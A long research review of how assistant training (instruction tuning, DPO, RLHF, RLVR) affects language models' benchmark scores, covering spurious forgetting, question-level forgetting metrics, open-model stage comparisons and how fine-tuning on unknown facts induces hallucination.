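Half of the questions in SQuAD 2.0 have no answer in the passage, so a scorer has to decide whether the model has declined to answer. The systems that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained whenever it passed a threshold. A model that writes free text has to decline in words, so Ouyang and colleagues told their models to write "Not in background" and used F1 to compare the reply with the expected text.

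The passage doesn't give the name of the 1937 whaling treaty, so a model asked for it might reply, "The passage does not give the name of the treaty". This is correct, but it shares only the word "not" with the required phrase, so its F1 is 20. "I don't know" shares no words with the phrase and scores 0, although OpenAI's own prompt for QuAC specifies exactly that reply. If the scorer applied the original all-or-nothing rule to the exact phrase, both replies would score 0.

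Reinforcement learning lowered the largest model's few-shot SQuAD score by 14 points. A change in wording alone would produce that whole loss if the model still declined to answer where it should, but on 28% of the unanswerable questions switched from the required phrase to a reply that earned nothing.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. Ouyang and colleagues report one score for answerable and unanswerable questions combined, so their table can't show whether it did, but the answers they released could. When the systems and people in Rajpurkar and colleagues' experiments wrongly answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers were exactly the plausible wrong answer that the crowdworker had planted. If InstructGPT's failures are mostly planted answers, the model was misreading the passage, but if they are mostly polite ways of declining, the scoring is at fault.

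A cautious model can also lose points on questions that do have answers, and more lenient marking won't restore those points. Adlakha and colleagues told their models to reply "I don't know" if the answer was not in the passages, then gave them passages that did contain it. On HotpotQA, whose questions draw on two passages at once, GPT-3.5 declined 25.5% of the time and Llama-2 61.5%. Without that instruction, and with passages from an ordinary search system, Llama-2's answers contained on average 70% of the words in the reference answer, so it could evidently find many of the answers it declined to give.

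### Spurious forgetting

*Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) offered a general explanation for such cases. A prompt rarely specifies its task completely, so a model has to infer what kind of text should come next. Under the paper's hypothesis, as summarised in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning skews this inference but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. If so, a different prompt should bring back an ability that seemed lost, and later researchers cite the 2024 paper as evidence that it can.

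Harmon and colleagues came across a simple example in Qwen2.5-Coder, a model with extra training on computer code. When they asked it a question such as who was president of the United States, in a chat format without worked examples, it might reply and then continue into code, often with the answer somewhere inside the code. Worked examples reduced the problem. The model still knew the answer, but a test that required a clean answer would have marked it wrong.

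Changing the prompt is an unreliable way to look for lost knowledge. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) devised a more systematic test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They invented people with birthdays, home cities, universities and employers, and trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of them. They then trained it to answer questions about the same people, which it learned to do almost perfectly. Finally, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people absent from its earlier training.

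Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the researchers took it at various points and retrained it for one pass on questions about half of the original material, then tested it on the other half. The retraining questions didn't contain the birthdays being tested, so if the model answered correctly, it must have kept those facts. After 150 steps, the recovered accuracy was still close to 100%, and by the end of training it was 96%. Without this retraining, the model scored about 20%.

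Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a given task. By their figures, nearly all of the apparent loss was spurious, and the test recovered all but about four points of it.

Why should training on some new facts make thousands of unrelated old ones inaccessible at once? Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, suggest an answer using a very small model of memory. Each fact i has a key, which stands for the question, and the model must use it to retrieve the answer. The keys have something in common because the questions have a common form:

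$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here μ is the part that all the keys share, e_i is the part specific to one fact, and α sets how much of the key is shared. When the model trains on new facts, each correction also moves the internal state h_a that belongs to an old fact a. To a good approximation, the movement is

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side does not depend on a, so every old fact moves in the same direction by the same amount. If the new answers all come from one part of the vocabulary, this movement makes answers from that part more probable everywhere, and they displace the old ones. But the old facts keep their positions relative to each other. At the worst point, most of them still had the correct answer ranked first among the answers from their own part of the vocabulary.

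If a shift affects everything in the same way, a single correction should undo it. Palit and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model, after training it on new facts had caused its recall of old ones to collapse. They removed the single largest direction from the change in each weight matrix, and most of the old facts came back. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. When the new facts were about invented people, recall also partly recovered on its own as training continued, before a slower, lasting decline. When they were about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered on its own, but removing the largest direction still restored most of it. The researchers tested only one small pretrained language model, so the mechanism may not be the main one in larger systems.

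It seems plausible that the same thing happens in assistant training. Helpful answers resemble each other in tone, length and opening words, so the corrections may well push the whole model in a common direction. This is an extrapolation, because Palit and colleagues taught their models facts rather than training them as assistants.

Training can still destroy an ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, found that models suppress an ability long before they lose it. They trained models on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret it, and they lost that ability only after many times more training.

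Suppression and the loss of internal structure respond differently to the learning rate η, which sets the size of each training step. After t steps, consistent pressure in one direction moves a weight a distance proportional to ηt, while random fluctuations move it a distance proportional to η√t. The time needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η under consistent pressure and 1/η² under random fluctuations. When Luo and colleagues cut the learning rate to a third, suppression took about three times as long and the loss of internal structure about nine times as long, as one would expect if consistent pressure causes the suppression and accumulated random fluctuations cause the loss.

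They saw a similar sequence in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Until about step 100, adding a little French to the training data restored the ability quickly, but after that recovery was much slower. So whether an ability is hidden or gone can depend on how long training continued. Luo and colleagues studied only supervised training and leave reinforcement learning to future work, and the experiments of Zheng's and Palit's groups were also supervised. This gap matters because most of InstructGPT's loss on few-shot SQuAD came from reinforcement learning.

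Users of the finished assistant can't get a fact that only retraining would recover, so to them it might as well be lost. The difference matters to the developer, who may be able to recover hidden knowledge with little effort but would have to teach the model lost knowledge again.

### Losses that scoring can't explain

Some losses appear even on tests where the wording of the model's answer can't affect the score. On HellaSwag, Ouyang and colleagues only compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the options, so the model wrote nothing, but its score with worked examples in the prompt still fell 5 points after instruction tuning. Harmon and colleagues also found forgetting on multiple-choice tests, but they had their models write out their reasoning and answer in a fixed format, so formatting problems could have lowered some scores.

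I think this objection defeats the wording explanation for HellaSwag.

A lower score does not show that the ability is gone. Comparing the probabilities of the answer options means the model doesn't have to write an answer, but it must still treat the prompt as the right kind of task, and training can disturb that. HellaSwag's options are also written in a particular style, so a model trained to write like a helpful assistant might give the right option a lower probability because it would have worded it differently. Nobody has shown that this accounts for the 5-point drop.

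Worked examples are a limited safeguard. They make wordiness an unlikely cause of lower scores on answerable questions, but they show the model how to decline only if one of the examples is unanswerable. They also can't be relied on to restore everything that training has hidden. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on questions about the original people fell to 10%, even though the question format never changed and the model retained the facts.

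Reinforcement learning lowered the largest InstructGPT model's few-shot DROP score by 8 points. Of the InstructGPT results, this drop is the hardest to attribute to scoring, because no DROP question calls for a special phrase. Something other than wording probably got worse, but we can't tell from the scores whether the model lost some of its ability to count and calculate or merely used it less reliably.

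Zheng and colleagues' recovery test would give less clear evidence for DROP than it did for birthdays. Practice on half of DROP's questions can improve a model's arithmetic on the rest, whereas one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. A fair version would give GPT-3 and the trained model the same brief practice and then compare their scores. If the gap closed, the ability had probably survived. If it remained, there would be a much stronger case that reinforcement learning had damaged it.

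## Open models compared stage by stage and question by question

An average score can stay the same while many of the answers behind it change. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly before assistant training. After training, it gets 100 of those wrong but correctly answers 100 that it used to miss. It scores 70% both times, so a table of averages would show no alignment tax, but someone who needed one of the 100 lost answers is worse off.

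Open models allow a closer comparison because anyone can ask them the same questions before and after each stage of training. Harmon and colleagues did this for almost 30 combinations of model and training method.

### Counting the answers that change

For each question, they recorded whether the model was right before and after training. They call the share of questions that went from right to wrong forgetting (F), and the share that went from wrong to right backward transfer (B). The average score changes by B − F, so it stays the same whether a model forgot 1% and gained 1% or forgot 10% and gained 10%.

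Most tests of knowledge are multiple-choice, so guessing complicates the count. A model that guesses right the first time and wrong the second seems to have forgotten something it never knew. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random. If its accuracy is a, lucky guesses then make up (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers. They multiply the share of lucky guesses before training by the share of wrong answers after it, and subtract the result:

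$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}), \qquad F_{\text{true}} = \max(F - F_{\text{chance}},\, 0)$$

Their example is a four-option test on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with raw forgetting of 10%:

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{0.20}{3} \times 0.30 = 0.02, \qquad F_{\text{true}} = 0.10 - 0.02 = 0.08$$

Adjusted forgetting is therefore 8%. The paper's text says "only about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formula and is presumably a slip.

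Harmon and colleagues also report the most that a model could have forgotten, which is the share of answers it knew before training:

$$F_{\text{max}} = \frac{k\,a_{\text{pre}} - 1}{k-1}$$

The model that started at 80% could answer (4 × 0.8 − 1)/3, or about 73%, of the questions without guessing. It could later no longer answer 8% of all the questions, which is about 11% of those it could answer at the start.

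The correction for guessing is probably too small. Suppose a model's knowledge doesn't change, and it knows 60% of the answers on a four-option test and guesses the other 40% afresh each time. It scores 70% before and after. A quarter of its guesses are right the first time, and three quarters of those are wrong the second time, so 40% × 1/4 × 3/4, or 7.5% of all questions, change from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3%, so the remaining 4.5% is counted as forgetting even though the model forgot nothing. This happens because the formula uses the same chance of a later wrong answer for every question, including those the model had to guess.

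Real models seem to repeat many of their guesses, which makes the error smaller. Harmon and colleagues measured 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer in INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model, though they suspect that its training barely changed it. If its guesses had been fresh and random, with four options per question, the formula would have left about 3% of each. So about one point of measured forgetting in a strong model may be noise. This noise is probably larger for weaker models, which guess more often.

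### Instruction tuning, question by question

The study used 12 public benchmarks, divided into nearly 100 subject areas and grouped into nine categories. Its comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions come closest to measuring an alignment tax. The table gives some of the results as percentages of all questions in a category, with the maximum possible forgetting in brackets.

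| Model | Forgotten, overall | Gained, overall | Forgotten, culture | Forgotten, knowledge | Forgotten, mathematics | Gained, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5 (50.2) | 10.5 | 11.7 (55.8) | 6.8 (47.3) | 7.7 (35.4) | 18.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 (58.6) | 11.0 | 16.5 (64.8) | 15.0 (58.4) | 4.2 (47.3) | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.0 (69.7) | 8.9 | 14.0 (76.4) | 23.4 (76.9) | 6.2 (57.9) | 17.8 |
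| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 (72.3) | 8.2 | 15.2 (78.9) | 15.3 (69.4) | 4.5 (64.4) | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 (54.5) | 11.4 | 25.3 (79.1) | 20.6 (60.8) | 7.3 (30.5) | 19.3 |

Harmon and colleagues describe this as low to moderate forgetting, with peaks in culture and knowledge and substantial gains in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case of a loss hidden by the overall average, which hardly moved because 10.8% forgetting was offset by 11.4% gains. In the culture category, the model initially answered 79.1% of the questions correctly but later got about a third of those wrong, or 25.3% of all the culture questions.

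Larger models forgot less overall. Among the Qwen models, forgetting fell only from 8.5% to 6.7%, but the larger models had more to forget. As a share of what each model knew, the loss fell from 17% at 3B to 9% at 32B. In the culture and knowledge categories, however, the 3B model forgot the least, and the 14B model forgot the most in knowledge.

The names of these two categories don't match their contents well. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one on film recommendations and one on sport. "Knowledge" includes general-knowledge exam questions, but also a task on counting objects and MCTest, a reading-comprehension test. A peak in "knowledge" could therefore come from worse counting or reading rather than forgotten facts, and the published averages don't separate these causes.

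The gains in mathematics are also hard to interpret, because Harmon and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned models under different conditions. The base models were given worked examples to teach them the answer format, while the tuned models had none. On MMLU, which supplies seven of the nine mathematics tasks, only the tuned models could write out their reasoning before answering. This probably accounts for some of the gain of 16 to 19 points. Harmon and colleagues think the gains largely reflect better use of knowledge the base models already had.

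Another of their comparisons suggests that this much forgetting can happen without a change of prompt. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B is the Qwen2.5 7B base model after further pretraining on code. Both are base models and both were given worked examples, yet the coder version forgot 7.6% and gained 6.2%. The same base model forgot a similar amount, 8.2%, during instruction tuning. Forgetting on this scale therefore also occurs outside assistant training, and may come with any long period of further training.

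Training base models to reason at length before answering had similar effects. The 8B Llama model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 forgot 9.3% and gained 15.4%. It gained 35 points in mathematics and lost 29 in culture. Harmon and colleagues didn't separate supervised training from reinforcement learning in these comparisons because the two looked alike, so the results can't show whether reinforcement learning does more damage.

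The largest losses were often failures to answer in the required form. A 7B version of Nemotron, trained on code reasoning starting from an already instruction-tuned model, showed 17.7% forgetting. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that the Nemotron models often put their answers inside Python code. The researchers warn that their measure may count such failures as forgetting.

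They also tested whether merging could undo the forgetting. Merging, or model averaging, combines the weights from before and after training:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

Mixing in even a little of the earlier model made Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and the reasoning model OpenThinker3-7B perform worse. The merged OpenThinker3 often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. An older model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights had become too different, and that two models may be too few, since earlier work often merged eight or more. None of the three merges combined a general base model with its ordinary instruction-tuned version, so they provide little evidence about whether merging can reduce an alignment tax.

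### DROP and PopQA after each training stage

Harmon's tests are all multiple-choice and don't include DROP or SQuAD. For DROP, the best open evidence comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model from each stage of training along with its scores. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same recipe to base models that the institute had trained itself.

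The recipe has three stages: instruction tuning (SFT) on up to about 940,000 prompts, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR rewards the model only when a program can confirm that its answer is correct, as with a mathematics problem. The recipe isn't strictly RLHF. For OLMo 2, GPT-4o rather than people rated the answers used in DPO for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following, and RLVR doesn't reward answers for pleasing people.

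These are F1 scores on DROP. The base scores in the Tülu rows are Walsh and colleagues' measurements of Llama 3.1.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Final minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 60.9 | 59.6 | 60.2 | 60.5 | −0.4 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 70.7 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.5 | +0.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 74.3 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 78.0 | +3.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 56.4 | 61.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | +6.2 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 78.9 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 74.3 | −4.6 |

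The largest InstructGPT model trained without a pretraining mix lost 7.5 points on DROP when given worked examples. None of the five open models lost that much, and three gained.

Score changes after SFT are more reliable than the change from base to SFT, because the base scores come from a separate evaluation with its own prompts. That difference could account for part of Tülu 3 8B's gain. The tuned models were all given DROP as plain text, with three worked examples and no chat template, the markup that normally separates the user's messages from the assistant's. This format is close to what a base model receives, and it may have helped the tuned models keep their answers short.

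The fall in Tülu 3 70B's score between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem. Preference training lowered its DROP score by 3.1 points, and it also lowered the model's score on PopQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions:

| Model | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 12.7 | 12.3 | 12.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 23.6 | 23.5 | 23.2 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.4 | 29.0 | 28.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 35.4 | 36.4 | 37.5 |
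| Tülu 3 8B | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 48.6 | 46.3 | 46.5 |
| Tülu 3 405B | 55.7 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

The figures are the percentage of answers that passed an exact-match test. The 405B model had three worked examples and the others had fifteen, so its row can't be compared directly with the rest. Most of the changes are too small to mean much. Tülu 3 70B lost 2.3 points during DPO, but OLMo 2 32B gained a point at the same stage and another 1.1 during RLVR. OLMo 2 32B's gain during DPO suggests that preference training with this recipe doesn't reliably damage recall in large models.

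Neither paper's stage table includes a PopQA score for the base model, so the tables show how preference training and reinforcement learning affected recall, but not how instruction tuning did.

A model can also forget facts while its PopQA score stays steady. Tülu 3 8B scored 29.3 after SFT and 29.1 at the end, but it may have lost some facts and gained others, as Llama 3.1 8B did in Harmon's tests. Counting the changed answers would show whether it did, and the count would need little correction for guessing because PopQA isn't multiple choice.

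TruthfulQA scores rose much more. In a multiple-choice version of the test, DPO raised the scores of the OLMo 2 models and the two smaller Tülu models by between 4 and 12 points, while their PopQA scores hardly changed. Tülu 3 70B gained 12.2 points on TruthfulQA and lost 2.3 on PopQA in the same stage. This supports the suspicion that InstructGPT's gain on TruthfulQA came partly from learning to avoid popular myths, since these models improved on TruthfulQA without recalling more facts on PopQA.

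RLVR changed scores very little, moving DROP by at most half a point and PopQA by at most 1.1 points. But it rewarded correct mathematics and precise compliance with instructions instead of human preferences, so these results don't show that developers have solved the problem InstructGPT had with reinforcement learning.

Evaluation settings can matter more than any of these stages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 20.2 on PopQA in the Tülu 3 paper and 28.4 in the OLMo 2 paper. Wording and format still distort DROP scores too. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct scored 34.2 on DROP, about 20 points below the 7B model from the same family. Lambert and colleagues attribute many of the lowest scores in their tables to models' failure to follow the format of the worked examples or to other repetitive errors.

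Another reason not to generalise from these small losses is that Lambert and colleagues consulted DROP, PopQA and TruthfulQA while developing Tülu 3. They chose training data and settings that improved the skills they wanted without doing much harm to the others. Their results are good evidence that developers can usually avoid a large loss on a test they monitor, but weaker evidence about abilities that nobody was checking, some of which users may well depend on.

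### Differences in data as well as method

Each stage of these recipes changes both the training data and the method. Tülu 3 70B's DROP score fell when training moved from imitating good answers to learning from preferences, but the mixture of prompts also changed, so the table can't show whether the method or the data caused the fall. Comparing models from different developers is even harder because their pretraining data also differ.

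Base models may already have been trained to follow instructions, which makes them a less clean starting point for comparison. Developers now often end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data. For OLMo 2, this phase included FLAN, a large collection of standard language tasks written as instructions, which made up about 17% of the 7B model's mixture. This may be one reason why instruction tuning lowered the OLMo 2 models' DROP scores so little, since it changed their task less. Any harm from the FLAN data would already be reflected in the base score.

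Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, went further by deliberately putting instruction data and written-out reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. They also released a set of 7B models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO, and checked that the reinforcement-learning data didn't overlap with the earlier training data. Comparing these models with their base would isolate the effect of that kind of reinforcement learning much better than the Tülu and OLMo 2 tables can.

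Comparing finished models across generations is much less informative. The final Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 30.9 on PopQA, compared with 37.2 for OLMo 2 32B Instruct in the same table. Over the same period, the institute's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics, rose from 49.2 to 96.2. Training in reasoning may have reduced the newer model's factual recall, but the two models also had different pretraining data. PopQA scores in the table also rose from 28.0 for Qwen 2.5 32B to 30.7 for Qwen 3 32B, which also reasons before answering.

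## Experiments on instruction tuning and invented facts

The comparisons between open models can't separate the effects of the training data from those of the training method. Controlled experiments isolate the effect of the data by changing it and holding everything else fixed. Several groups have used them to study one suspected cause of invented facts, which is training on example answers that contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining.

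### Schulman's argument about demonstrations

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the suspicion in a 2023 talk. According to a report by The Decoder, he described a language model as holding a kind of graph of facts from its pretraining text, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers. If the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of *Star Wars*, and the answer is already in the graph, the model learns to answer from stored facts. But if the data also include a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film, and that title isn't in the graph, the model learns to answer even when it lacks the relevant fact.

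The same example can therefore help one model and harm another. For example, a developer might train two models on the Han Solo question when only Model A's pretraining data covered the film.

| Demonstration | Effect on Model A, which knows the title | Effect on Model B, which doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | It learns to state a fact it knows | It learns to produce a plausible title without knowing one |
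| "I don't know" | It learns to withhold a fact it knows | It learns to admit ignorance |

A correct answer still teaches Model B the wrong lesson. The contractor who writes the demonstration can't prevent this by being careful and accurate, because they can't see what either model knows.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explained what "Solo" could teach Model B. The model may memorise the answer, which does no harm but doesn't help it with other questions, or it may generalise and learn to make things up. The problem also arises when a stronger model writes the demonstrations. The weaker model learns to invent answers that the stronger one knew, and may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger one could not. Leo Gao's *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* (2021) had already made the general point that a model becomes overconfident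 when it imitates someone who knows more than it does, and underconfident when it imitates someone who knows less.

Goldberg thought the argument was provably correct, but some of his readers disagreed. One objected that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, Model B should learn that the film is called *Solo*, as it would have in pretraining. Experiments are needed to determine whether Model B learns the fact, the habit of guessing, or both.

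### What models do with unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the habit of guessing. Their hypothesis was that a model which can't work out the answers to unfamiliar training questions can still reduce its training loss, by finding the mixture of responses that fits those questions best on average:

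$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples, s_i is the response attached to example i, and L is the loss. In instruction tuning, L is −log P(s_i), and the sum is smallest when P gives each response a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. If 70% of those examples have the response "I don't know", the best P gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.7. This P doesn't depend on the question, so the model can use it for any unfamiliar question.

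The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one version of the training data, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second model's moved towards an even split between B and C.

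They then used TriviaQA, where the model writes its answer. They measured how unfamiliar a question was by sampling 12 answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones, and they trained three models:

| Responses in the training data | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More and more replies of "I don't know" |
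| "I don't know" for the same number of questions, chosen at random | About as many replies of "I don't know" as on familiar questions |

The last two models were trained on equally many examples of "I don't know", but only the one whose examples were paired with unfamiliar questions learned when to say it. This supports Schulman's argument quite directly. But base models already guess, so the result doesn't show that instruction tuning makes them guess more. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that overconfident wrong predictions appear in pretraining when a model starts to acquire facts. Demonstrations may therefore preserve the habit of guessing more often than they create it.

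### Losing facts the model already knew

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning unfamiliar facts also makes a model worse at using the facts it already has. They used PaLM 2-S, the middle size in a family of Google base models, and EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions generated from the Wikidata database.

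The researchers first had to find out how well the model could answer the questions. They asked each one with ten different prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the answer produced by choosing the most probable word at every step, plus 16 answers sampled with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four grades.

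| Grade | Result when asked | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 25% |
| Weakly known | Only a sampled answer is ever right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
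| Unknown | No answer is ever right | Where is Benedict located? | 34% |

The "unknown" grade seems reliable. Even after fine-tuning, models answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions correctly.

The researchers trained each copy of the model on 6,142 questions, varying the share of unknown facts but keeping the mix of topics the same. No person, place or other name appeared in both the training and test questions, so the training couldn't teach the model the test answers. Each run lasted 50 passes through the data, enough for the model to learn every example. The researchers also recorded the results with early stopping, which means ending training when accuracy on separate development questions is highest, usually after 5 to 10 passes.

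The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the early-stopping point, they had learned most of the known examples but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of models trained on a single grade of fact and of one trained on the natural mixture, in which about a third of the facts were unknown.

| Training data | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, early stopping | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
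|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of the highly known questions wrong, although the base model had answered them correctly with every prompt. Long training by itself did little damage, since 50 passes on highly known facts lowered accuracy by only half a point. With the natural mixture, training too long also lowered overall accuracy only slightly, by 1.7 points.

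Gekhman and colleagues summarised the relationship with a regression:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

N_kn and N_unk are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned so far, and |D| is the total number of examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning all of the unknown ones should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4 points. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 passes, a drop of 4.2 points, which is very close to the prediction.

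The damage extended to kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning unknown facts about where places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. On seven such kinds of question, the effect was weaker but still present, with a coefficient of −3.0 for unknown facts.

When Gekhman and colleagues updated all the weights, the model eventually learned the new facts but lost others. This answers the objection that a full update would simply add knowledge.

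### A habit of guessing or ordinary forgetting

Gekhman and colleagues took the spread of errors to other kinds of question as a sign that the model had learned to answer without drawing on its knowledge. But they counted any wrong answer to a previously known question as a hallucination, whether the model had lost the fact or still retained it. Except in a separate experiment on abstention, nothing in the training encouraged their models to decline a question. A drop in accuracy could therefore come from forgetting, without any change in the model's tendency to guess.

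*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that the main cause of these hallucinations is forgetting, which happens because new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. In one experiment, researchers taught a model that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece. The model then made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When they replaced the name with a code such as "Loc_fcfb42", the model's answers about real cities were unaffected, even after it had learned many new facts.

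A learned habit of guessing can't easily explain this difference. The model had no more information about Loc_fcfb42 than about Bergadena, so training on either name should have taught it to guess. Interference explains the difference easily, because only Bergadena resembles the names of real cities. It also fits Palit and colleagues' account, in which training on new facts displaces old ones whose internal representations overlap with theirs.

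The Bergadena experiment doesn't contradict Kang and colleagues' results, because it looked at questions the model could answer before training. Kang and colleagues looked at questions the model couldn't answer, where it copied the style of response it had seen for similar cases. Demonstrations with unknown facts may well do both kinds of harm, for different reasons.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found another possible mechanism in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a main subject of study, and taught some of these facts to a model, usually Qwen2.5-1.5B, in extra pretraining. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four types of fact. When the questions about one type concerned only people who were not in its earlier training data, the model's accuracy on known facts of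 that type fell by more than half.

Training on unknown facts reduced the model's attention to the person's name as it began to produce the answer. A name the model has never seen doesn't help it predict a university, so it presumably learns to rely on the rest of the question. But it needs the name to retrieve a fact it has already learned about someone. Larger drops in attention tended to accompany worse errors, though this correlation alone doesn't prove causation.

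### From quiz questions to instruction data

Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, using only short questions and no other tasks. Ordinary instruction data also include requests to write, summarise and explain, and most answers are much longer. Some evidence suggests that the effect also occurs with such data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduces it in open-domain instruction data and cites earlier experiments that found it in long answers. In one of these, which Gekhman and colleagues describe, Lin and colleagues compared models trained on text that a pretrained model had written with or without retrieved documents. The model trained on text written with retrieved documents was less factual.

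The size of the effect in ordinary assistant training is much less certain, because it depends on how many facts in the data are new to the model. Measuring this takes a lot of work. Gekhman and colleagues had to generate more than 15 million answers to grade their questions, and a long demonstration would first have to be split into separate claims. The grades also apply to only one base model, since another model will know different facts.

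Even if developers measured the overall share of unknown facts, that might not be enough to judge the risk. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5% and 100% of the known facts of one type with unknown ones. When they kept the remaining known facts of that type in the training data, accuracy at first declined slowly. When they removed them, leaving only unknown facts of that type, even the smallest amounts did severe damage. Less practice with that type of question can't fully explain the damage, because accuracy on unrelated real-world questions also fell. A broad dataset could therefore contain few unknown facts overall and still do harm if they are concentrated in a specialist subject where every fact is unknown to the model.

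The length of training matters too. In Gekhman's experiments, unknown facts did little harm in the first 5 to 10 passes, but they harmed Dang's models in a standard run of three, so the number of passes is evidently not a safe guide across different data and models. Ouyang and colleagues chose InstructGPT's 16 passes of instruction tuning by people's ratings rather than by factual recall, so they may have trained beyond the point where recall was best without noticing.

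One of Goldberg's readers pointed out that InstructGPT seems to contradict the argument, because its instruction-tuned models hallucinated less than GPT-3. But those figures cover only closed-domain hallucinations, which occur in tasks such as summarizing a supplied text. The contractor can read that text too, and so knows what information the model has. Schulman's argument is about answers from memory, where the contractor doesn't know this, so it is compatible with fewer hallucinations in summaries.

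The same demonstrations should cause less hallucination in a larger base model, because fewer of the facts will be new to it. Schulman similarly predicted that Alpaca and models like it, which developers had trained on the output of OpenAI's much larger models, would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more.

### Filtering and relabelling the training data

The simplest remedy is to remove unknown facts from the demonstrations. When Gekhman and colleagues did this, it made almost no difference at the early-stopping point but prevented most of the decline from longer training. They note that Meta also tried to keep the instruction data for its Llama 3 models consistent with what the models had learned in pretraining.

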